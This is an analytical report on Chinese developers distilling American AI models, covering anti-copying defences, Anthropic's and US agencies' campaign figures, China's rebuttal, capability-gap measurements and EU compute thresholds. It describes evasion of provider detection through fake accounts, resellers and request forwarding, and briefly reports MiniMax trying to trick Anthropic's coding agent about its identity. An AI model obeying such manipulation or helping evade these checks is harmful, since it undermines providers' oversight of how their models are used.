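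Judging many requests together should reduce the errors. In February Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless by itself, but becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Even then the provider can alter answers for the wrong people. Resellers mix copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so a correctly flagged account may pass altered answers to someone who isn't training a model. Researchers who test models also send thousands of similar prompts, and secretly altered answers could corrupt their results.

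If a provider secretly alters its outputs, a customer it wrongly suspects of copying may use subtly worse code without any reason to suspect the provider, whereas a customer blocked by mistake can complain or go elsewhere. Javaheri and colleagues found that changes strong enough to hold back a student model usually degraded the teacher's answers badly too, so providers can't count on harmless changes to avoid this problem. Secret alteration is therefore hard to justify unless the provider is nearly certain that the customer is copying its model, and in that case it could close the account instead.

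### What the defences do to the price

None of these defences stops a capable copier while leaving the answers fully useful to everyone else, but they can make copying more expensive. The 26 billion tokens in the worked example cost about $1 million at the price of Claude Fable 5.2. If the same spending now yields between a tenth and a hundredth as much reasoning, the same amount of reasoning would cost $10 million to $100 million, more than the student's own base run. This estimate is probably too high, since part of the drop may come from copiers who gave up or switched providers. Anthropic warns that copiers will turn to less protected models unless other companies build similar defences. The price has hardly changed for copiers who are content with summaries or an open-weight teacher.

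Refusing to answer comes closest to a real barrier against copying. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block answers to cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that these safeguards kept a rival from copying the model's skills in that field. Security professionals can't get those answers either, so refusal is practical only in a few dangerous fields.

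## Reports of large copying campaigns

Most public evidence of large copying campaigns comes from American AI companies and the US government. They have published totals and accusations but very little of the data behind them. Chinese papers, patents and job advertisements separately document copying, mostly on a much smaller scale.

### The first accusations

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI began raising concerns privately at about the same time.

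In a memo to a House of Representatives committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically and had disguised their requests by sending them through third parties. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that the memo also mentioned Chinese university laboratories. In the same week, Google warned that similar attempts to copy Gemini had increased over the previous year.

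Later that month, Anthropic published figures for individual companies. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic linked the accounts to companies by comparing internet addresses, shared infrastructure and metadata (the technical details that accompany a request). In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

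Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. The timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This shows that a copier can start collecting a new model's answers almost as soon as the model is available. The switch alone doesn't prove copying, because an ordinary software company might also move quickly to a better model.

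Outsiders can't check this matching without Anthropic's internal records. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that some critics saw the accusations as an attempt to protect Anthropic's market position by encouraging tighter rules on Chinese competitors. Anthropic would benefit from such rules, but its disclosures are also embarrassing, since they show that it answered millions of requests from customers it was trying to keep out. OpenAI, a competitor with its own records, had also accused DeepSeek.

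### Larger counts in June and September

On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign. It said operators linked to Alibaba had used roughly 25,000 fake accounts to hold about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). In the letter, Anthropic blamed Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

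That figure was out of date by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese developers and gives minimum counts for five. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran throughout the period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
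| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two developers are MiniMax and SenseTime.

The totals cover such different periods that ranking by them is misleading. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. The June and September figures for Alibaba also overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times the figure Anthropic gave for it in February. DeepSeek may have copied far more by then, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising DeepSeek's requests.

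The number of accounts is an even worse guide to a campaign's size. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. The accounts that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges each over their lifetimes.

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from an American think tank, adds the February and June figures to get a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges. It warns that the figures come from the provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

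### What an exchange count includes

An exchange is one request and one answer, and many of the exchanges in these totals probably never became training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The rest would only have served customers. The forwarding could also distort measurements of Moonshot's models, because anyone who tested Kimi through the company's own service may sometimes have been testing Claude.

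Other requests were for help preparing data. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges during ten days in June to Zhipu, and says most of them had Claude clean up text Zhipu had already collected. Xiaomi had Claude rework and judge conversations between Xiaomi's own models and their users. These jobs can improve a student model's training data, but they don't each produce a new demonstration of how Claude solves a problem.

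Agents also inflate exchange counts, because a programming agent calls the model again after each step. One task can easily take dozens of exchanges. If each task took 50, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover about 3 million tasks.

The counts also miss some copying. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so people there buy access from resellers, some of which save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to AI developers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such conversations. It could therefore train on Claude's answers without sending the requests itself, and Anthropic's records would show only the original users.

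Lawfare lists professors, students, technology workers, software developers and smaller resellers among this market's paying customers. SCSP points out that a request that arrives through an intermediary isn't evidence of distillation. An account may also carry requests from more than one developer. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Linking traffic to a developer is therefore more error-prone than counting a known customer's requests.

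Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which is odd for a company that makes its own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations. That is plausible, but the same facts would fit if MiniMax wanted the resale income and preferred to hide its name. *Inside the Gray Market* cautions that an investigation of this resale market by the newsletter ChinaTalk relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

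Even so, the largest campaigns almost certainly produced enough text to train a student model. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, Alibaba collected about 300 billion. 2% of that would exceed the roughly 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models.

Anthropic has some evidence that developers used the material they collected. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, so Anthropic could see part of SenseTime's work after collection. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three generations of Qwen models.

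Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But the gains depend on the student model, and even Just Security, which favours sanctions against the accused companies, acknowledges that they are difficult to measure from outside.

### What the US government has claimed

The U.S. government took up the companies' accusations in April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House memorandum accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, but that Kratsios argued copied abilities might not hold up as detection improves. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February, so the cable may be repeating Anthropic's evidence rather than confirming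 it.

The accusation about Kimi K3 was more specific. Kratsios wrote on 22 July that Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. He also said Moonshot had trained its models on advanced GB300 servers, some of them possibly in Thailand. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) notes that he didn't explain how the government had concluded that K3 learned from Claude Fable. Moonshot hadn't answered CyberScoop's request for comment when the article appeared.

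Anthropic's September account doesn't fit this accusation very well. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which wanted the model's cybersecurity skills and gave up because of the safeguards. In the Moonshot traffic Anthropic examined most closely, the great majority of requests went to Claude Opus. Moonshot may have reached Fable by a route Anthropic hadn't traced, or the government may have secret evidence. For now, the evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers is much stronger than the evidence that Fable's answers shaped K3.

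The broadest official statement is the 8 September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also says that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding agent into believing that it was a MiniMax product. StepFun isn't among the seven developers in Anthropic's September report, which suggests that the agencies had other sources.

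According to the advisory, distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak. A company may collect many answers because they are cheap, or because they save time on one stage of training. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that both still do a lot of their own research.

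The advisory's timeline also conflicts with the models' release dates. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Three of them came out after that period. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Most of the others came out too late to have influenced the original V3, released in December 2024, or the original R1, released in January 2025. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly existed early enough.

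Later revisions could explain most of this. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times, and released V3.2 in December 2025. If the agencies count all these versions as R1 and V3, the list makes sense, but then the copying must have continued after mid-2025. The advisory doesn't separate the versions, so a reader can't tell which American model supposedly contributed to which DeepSeek model.

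The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published. Moonshot could have run that model on its own computers without a false account, so the model doesn't belong in a list of covertly copied ones. The agencies seem to have combined different kinds of use without sorting them carefully, though this doesn't refute the rest of the advisory.

The dates matter most for the dispute over DeepSeek's costs. The advisory calls the company's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, which predates Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, so it can't be missing the cost of answers from those models. It could be missing the cost of answers from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but that cost was probably small. Even at $40 per million tokens, today's price for a leading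 model's output, 10 billion tokens would cost $400,000, or about 7% of $5.6 million.

The figure is misleading mainly because it leaves out the cost of experiments. The agencies' point is stronger if "true cost" includes what OpenAI spent to build the teacher model. But by that standard, the reported cost of almost any model that learned from another company's outputs would be too low.

### What Chinese documents show

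AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how Reuters reporters went through over 300 documents from China, among them research papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government publications. In many of these documents, Chinese researchers and companies describe their own work, so the review doesn't depend on an American company's ability to identify its customers.

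In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. An Alibaba paper from April 2025 describes using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. The team refined and scored this material before training smaller Qwen models. In 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate a group of programming agents.

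These projects confirm that training on American models' answers is normal practice in China, including at one of the accused companies. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they pay once for the answer to a hard question and can then train on it repeatedly. Other documents show companies building software to automate the process and specialist workers preparing the data.

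The review doesn't confirm Anthropic's totals. A set of 10,750 examples is tiny compared with 151 million exchanges, and researchers who name their teacher model in a published paper aren't hiding what they do. It isn't clear that all of these projects broke the rules. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models but allows exceptions, and a university experiment is a less obvious violation than a commercial rival's training run. A company that runs thousands of false accounts is unlikely to describe them in a patent, so papers and patents will tend to show the most innocent cases.

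The government documents are relevant to the advisory's claim about official awareness. They encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers, but don't instruct companies to distil American models. Beijing clearly knows about the technique and supports it, but it is harder to establish whether officials know about particular campaigns.

An earlier Reuters review, which drew on material from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, found that researchers linked to the Chinese military also widely use distillation. They usually aim to produce a small, specialised model that they can run on local equipment, according to the version in MyJoyOnline. The experiments on narrow skills suggest that this is easier to achieve than matching a frontier model.

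Reuters's sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

### China's reply and the charge of double standards

In April, the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the White House's claims as "baseless allegations", according to *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*. China's Ministry of Commerce replied more fully on 27 July, after the accusation about Kimi K3. Its spokesperson said the US accusations had no actual evidence or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry also called the September advisory groundless and threatened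 countermeasures if Washington acted on it, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

The July statement also argues that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. This is somewhat persuasive for K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. Lambert also thinks K3 came too early for Claude Fable 5 to have influenced it much. But the argument doesn't work for copying in general. MiniMax turned to a new Claude model within a day, and training a student model on the collected answers can take only hours. A developer could also train a nearly finished model on a rival's answers.

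Anthropic and the US agencies accept that distillation is often legitimate. Their main complaint is about the false identities, the hidden origin of requests and the use of answers to build a competing product against the provider's terms. The ministry's defence of distillation as a normal and neutral technique does not answer that complaint, and neither of its published statements deals with the fake accounts. In private, Chinese officials seem to have been a little more flexible. A US official told Reuters that, at a July meeting with American counterparts in Chengdu, they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment.

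The charge of double standards has more substance. The ministry says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, though it names none in its statement. American companies have certainly distilled each other's models, as Musk admitted in court about xAI. But a company that distills an open-weight Chinese model usually has the developer's permission, so the practice is not very comparable to a campaign run through false accounts.

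American developers' treatment of other people's writing is a closer parallel. They trained their models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, mostly without asking or paying its authors, and several face lawsuits over it. CyberScoop notes that this makes it hard to say who owns what an AI system has learned. Fortune (2026) found the line between theft and standard industry practice unclear when Anthropic made its first accusations. An author whose book helped train Claude might reasonably wonder why Claude's answers deserve more protection than the book. That is a good objection to calling distillation theft, but it doesn't excuse the resellers who, according to Anthropic, opened many of the accounts with stolen payment cards and login details.

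## Measurements of the gap between leaders and followers

Since 2023, Chinese developers have taken between about three months and more than a year to match each new American model. If copying were both cheap and complete, they would do so within weeks. Nobody can observe how long they would have taken without copying, so that is much harder to estimate.

### Points and months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, so it can compare models that were not all run on the same benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

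SCSP charted the best American and Chinese scores on this index. The gap between them was about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 it had grown to about 9. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5. Both models date from summer 2026, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so this figure is somewhat out of date.

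Differences of a few points don't mean much. SCSP read its charted values off by eye, and the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates a score of 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as new results come in. The November 2025 gap is about 9 points in its older table and about 8 in its newer one.

A lag in months is easier to interpret. If a follower reaches score $s$ on date $t_F$, and $L(t)$ is the leaders' best score on date $t$, the lag is

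$$t_F - \min\{t : L(t) \ge s\}$$

A follower's lag is the time since a leader first scored as high. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 145 when Moonshot released it on 6 November 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score on its release in April, so the lag was a little under seven months. But OpenAI had announced o3 the previous December. If the announced version was already that good, the lag was more than ten months. Measures based on public releases therefore understate how far followers trail the models leaders have in their laboratories.

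By the same method, K3 was about three months behind. It scored 158, roughly the same as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released twelve weeks before K3.

Points and months needn't move together. If the leaders speed up, a follower that stays exactly six months behind will trail by more points.

Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, Epoch compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because most of the best open models are Chinese. The average lag was four months, or 8 points. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

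Pilz and colleagues' curves do not show whether followers reach a given capability three months or three years after the leaders. Measurements in 2026 have put the gap in general ability at three to eight months. The eight-month figure comes from the US government, which uses different tests.

### How the choice of tests changes the answer

CAISI borrows its method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability $\theta_i$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta_j$ for each task. The probability that the model solves the task is

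$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI (2026) places models' abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 when CAISI tested it in April, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves nine times in ten, V4 Pro would succeed about four times in ten.

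CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The choice of tests therefore changed the estimated lag by a factor of four.

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 shows where the differences come from. The table gives scores in per cent.

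| Test | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 98.6 | 97.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 95.5 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Yes | 81.0 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 70.5 | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | No | 78.0 | 41.7 | 43.8 |

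All the models score close to full marks on the mathematics test, so it can't separate them. A developer that reports mainly tests of this kind will seem to have caught up. Developers also know what the public benchmarks look like and can train on similar problems, including a teacher model's answers to them. Small student models closed most of the gap on just such tests. Developers can prepare less for PortBench, which isn't public. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. The gap is almost as wide on the hacking puzzles, which are public but much harder than the mathematics, so secrecy isn't the whole explanation.

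Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Chinese developers approach benchmarks differently, which makes them look a little closer to the frontier than they are. He thinks they need good scores to get noticed.

CAISI's figure also depends on its choices. It committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, which rules out picking tests to suit the results. But it gives five fields equal weight, so a single test of abstract reasoning, on which V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%, counts as much as three mathematics tests combined. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench. CAISI is also part of a government that has accused these developers of copying, and it may not be free to decide what to publish. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited press reports that CAISI had been blocked from releasing assessments of models.

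Ratings by ordinary users produce the smallest gaps. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. A month later, CAISI measured a gap of eight months. According to Rogelberg (2026), Stanford's finding rests on scores from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

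A percentage lead in Arena score is hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. If the leader has 1,500 points, a 2.7% lead is 40 points, which on the usual formula means that voters prefer the leader 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave the 56% unchanged but cut the lead to 1.6%. Voters are also swayed by style, like the crowd workers who in 2023 rated imitations of ChatGPT highly because they sounded like ChatGPT, so a student model that has learned its teacher's style will do better on Arena than on PortBench.

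K3 is the clearest example of how the gap varies by task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 in Arena's test of front-end coding, the visible parts of websites. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published results from cyberattack tests. Across 41 software flaws, K3 never built an exploit that would let an attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 still completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, so it is far from harmless. But a regulator worried about cyberattacks would learn little from its Arena rating, or even from its score of 158.

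### How much of the narrowing distillation explains

American officials, including the one who spoke to Reuters, attribute most of China's progress to distillation. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's "apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". SCSP is more careful, acknowledging real gains in Chinese engineering and warning that benchmark data can't separate them from the effects of copying.

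The timing supports the official view only in part. On SCSP's chart, nearly all the narrowing took place between September 2023 and January 2025. The gap grew again during 2025. The US agencies date the copying to late 2024 or earlier, and the largest campaigns Anthropic has described were in 2026. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, since training on ChatGPT's answers was common in 2023. Still, the documented campaigns can't explain a narrowing that mostly came before them, though they could explain some of the later fall from about 9 points to 5.

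Followers clearly get more out of their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 with about eleven times as much, though Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Training on a stronger model's outputs could produce a saving like this, but so could better algorithms or learning from what others had published in the meantime.

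Lambert doesn't think distillation is a crucial factor, although he takes the large campaigns seriously. In February he estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. He doubted the effect would be easy to see in the lag.

The technical case for this view is that a teacher model mainly supplies the first successes that reinforcement learning needs. A developer can also get these by having its own model attempt each problem many times and training it on the attempts that worked. DeepSeek's large base model, for example, learned to reason without a teacher. Once a model has those first successes, progress depends on varied tasks, reliable automatic grading and good engineering, which the developer has to provide itself.

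This is convincing for a large developer, but learning without a teacher model takes repeated attempts, which use computing power that Chinese developers lack. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model also did much better when trained on R1's examples than with reinforcement learning alone, so learning from a teacher can matter a good deal, at least for smaller models.

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks distillation helps Chinese developers make up for a shortage of training data. American developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts write and check training examples. Xu visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026 and found no comparable industry there. One team told his group that it had tried Chinese suppliers and found their work poor. Xu thinks China could build such an industry far more easily than advanced chipmaking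 machines, because the industry needs customers more than new technology. If China did build one, losing access to American models would be a temporary setback.

He expected independent developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to suffer most. Labs inside large companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen, can draw on data from the rest of the business. Xu noted that Anthropic hadn't caught any of these company-owned labs copying, but Anthropic has since attributed the largest copying campaign against it to Alibaba. Labs with rich parent companies evidently still want a rival's answers, though they might cope better with losing them.

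Much of this dispute is about what "temporary" means. K3 trailed GPT-5.5 by roughly three months, so a six-month setback would triple the lag. Xu and American officials could both be right if he called that setback temporary and they called it a success.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 from Fable, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that the two models' public releases were only about two weeks apart. Axios dates Fable's arrival to June, but the interval is short either way. Like the Chinese ministry's argument from release dates, this is a good reply to the claim that Moonshot copied Fable, but it doesn't address whether Moonshot copied older Claude models.

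Comparing fields doesn't settle the matter either. K3's poor results on cyberattacks fit The Decoder's suggestion that Claude's refusals left K3 little to learn from, but GLM-5.2 lagged less on cyber tasks than it did overall. CAISI found that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months, and GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six.

### The delays of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American companies made their models harder to copy, which should have shown how much Chinese developers relied on copying. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but hadn't done so. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta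 models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a source who said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's work.

A new US licensing rule that makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad took effect on 19 November, weeks after Anthropic announced its safeguards. Training a large model takes months, so both measures will have affected any GLM-5.5 or Kimi K4 released in 2027.

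According to the reports, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it loses overseas computing entirely. That would delay K4 until about the middle of 2027. This is a forecast, and it doesn't measure the effect of losing Claude's answers. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for K3. K4 was going to be difficult anyway. Moonshot planned it as a much larger model than K3 and was already looking for more Nvidia chips in July, as Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*.

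Z.ai's delay is somewhat better evidence about distillation. The company missed its target in the same month the chip rule began, so the rule can hardly have caused all of the original delay, though it could now push the release into 2027. But GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, the model Z.ai released in the meantime, and a project of that size can run late for many reasons. Z.ai has also begun to use its own data centre with Chinese chips, which makes it less dependent on foreign computing but may cause further delays. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and the distillation crackdown together as reasons the lag could reach nine months.

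Even exact figures for both delays wouldn't be enough to separate their causes, because there are only two companies and at least four possible causes: lost access to other models' answers, lost chips, larger models and unfamiliar hardware. The crackdown also didn't end distillation. Moonshot has reportedly switched to models from Google and Meta, so we can't infer from its delay what would happen to a developer with no model to distill from. Most of the news stories repeat what a few anonymous insiders told Reuters and The Information, so they don't independently confirm one another.

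The reports suggest that distillation matters, since someone close to each company said that losing the answers it used for distillation had slowed its work. They also suggest that Chinese progress depends on more than copying, since Z.ai released GLM-5.4 while the safeguards were in force. Z.ai says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters, but this claim deserves the same caution as its claims for GLM-5.2 until someone outside the company tests it on unfamiliar tasks.

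### Evidence that would settle the matter

The cleanest evidence would come from matched training runs with and without a rival's answers, and Anthropic could run a useful approximation. It has records of 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 that it attributes to Moonshot. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6 in April, so Anthropic, or a government institute working with it, could train K2.6 on those exchanges and test the result on private benchmarks. K3 scored about 6 points higher than K2.6 on Epoch AI's index. If the exchanges alone produced most of that improvement, the official account would look much stronger, while a gain of a point or less would do the same for Lambert's and Xu's. The experiment would miss any gain from combining the exchanges with Moonshot's own reinforcement learning, so it would need a second version that gave the same further training to two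 copies of K2.6, one trained on the exchanges and one not.

Outsiders could also learn more from the delays if they knew how many answers each developer collected each month, how much computing power it had, and how its models scored on tests it had never seen. They would need a case in which only the supply of answers or only the supply of computing power changes. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe. If it finds enough and its models still fall further behind, the loss of Claude's and GPT's answers becomes the likelier cause. If Z.ai's Chinese chips prove adequate and its next models keep pace without those answers, Xu will have been right about the setback.

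## How compute thresholds and chip controls treat a copied model

The developer in the worked example used about 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on a base run and another 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> to train the model to imitate a stronger one. If it released the copy in Europe or the United States, it would have very few legal duties. The combined total is less than a third of the European threshold for risky models and less than a thirtieth of California's.

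### What Europe counts

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as a general-purpose model if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the Commission presumes that the model poses systemic risk, a category for dangers specific to the most advanced models. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market, including a foreign company that uploads its weights to a public site.

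The copy in the example falls between the two amounts, so its developer has only the lighter duties. If the developer publishes the weights under a free licence, it doesn't have to provide the documentation either.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, developers count all the compute that contributed to a model's abilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public. A developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count compute used for safety tests, for experiments that only taught its staff something, or for training a parent model used in distillation.

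The guidelines don't mention answers bought from another company. Read literally, they include them, because the rule depends on whether the data is public and makes no exception for data that someone else's chips produced. A copier would find this hard to calculate, since it doesn't know how large the teacher is. But the answer makes almost no difference to the total. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a teacher with 200 billion active parameters (an assumed figure) would need

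$$2 \times (200\times10^{9}) \times (26\times10^{9}) \approx 1\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

to write the 26 billion tokens in the example. The copy's total would still round to 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. To reach 10<sup>25</sup>, the copier would have to buy about 18 trillion tokens, which would cost roughly $700 million at the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

Leaving out the compute used to train the teacher matters much more. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites estimates of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-5. If a student's total included its teacher's compute, every student of either model would exceed the European threshold. That would reflect where much of the student's ability came from, but it would also put a university team with a few hundred dollars and a small LLaMA model under the same duties as OpenAI. The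 Commission's choice is therefore defensible, but it makes a copy's legal status depend on the copier's own compute, which distillation keeps small.

### Copies built on a downloaded model

A copier that downloads its base model may have no duties. The Commission treats someone who modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the base model in the example, a third is about 9.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and the copying stage uses about 1/190 of that. Even training on 325 billion tokens of answers, the largest set in the earlier cost table, would use about 6% of the threshold.

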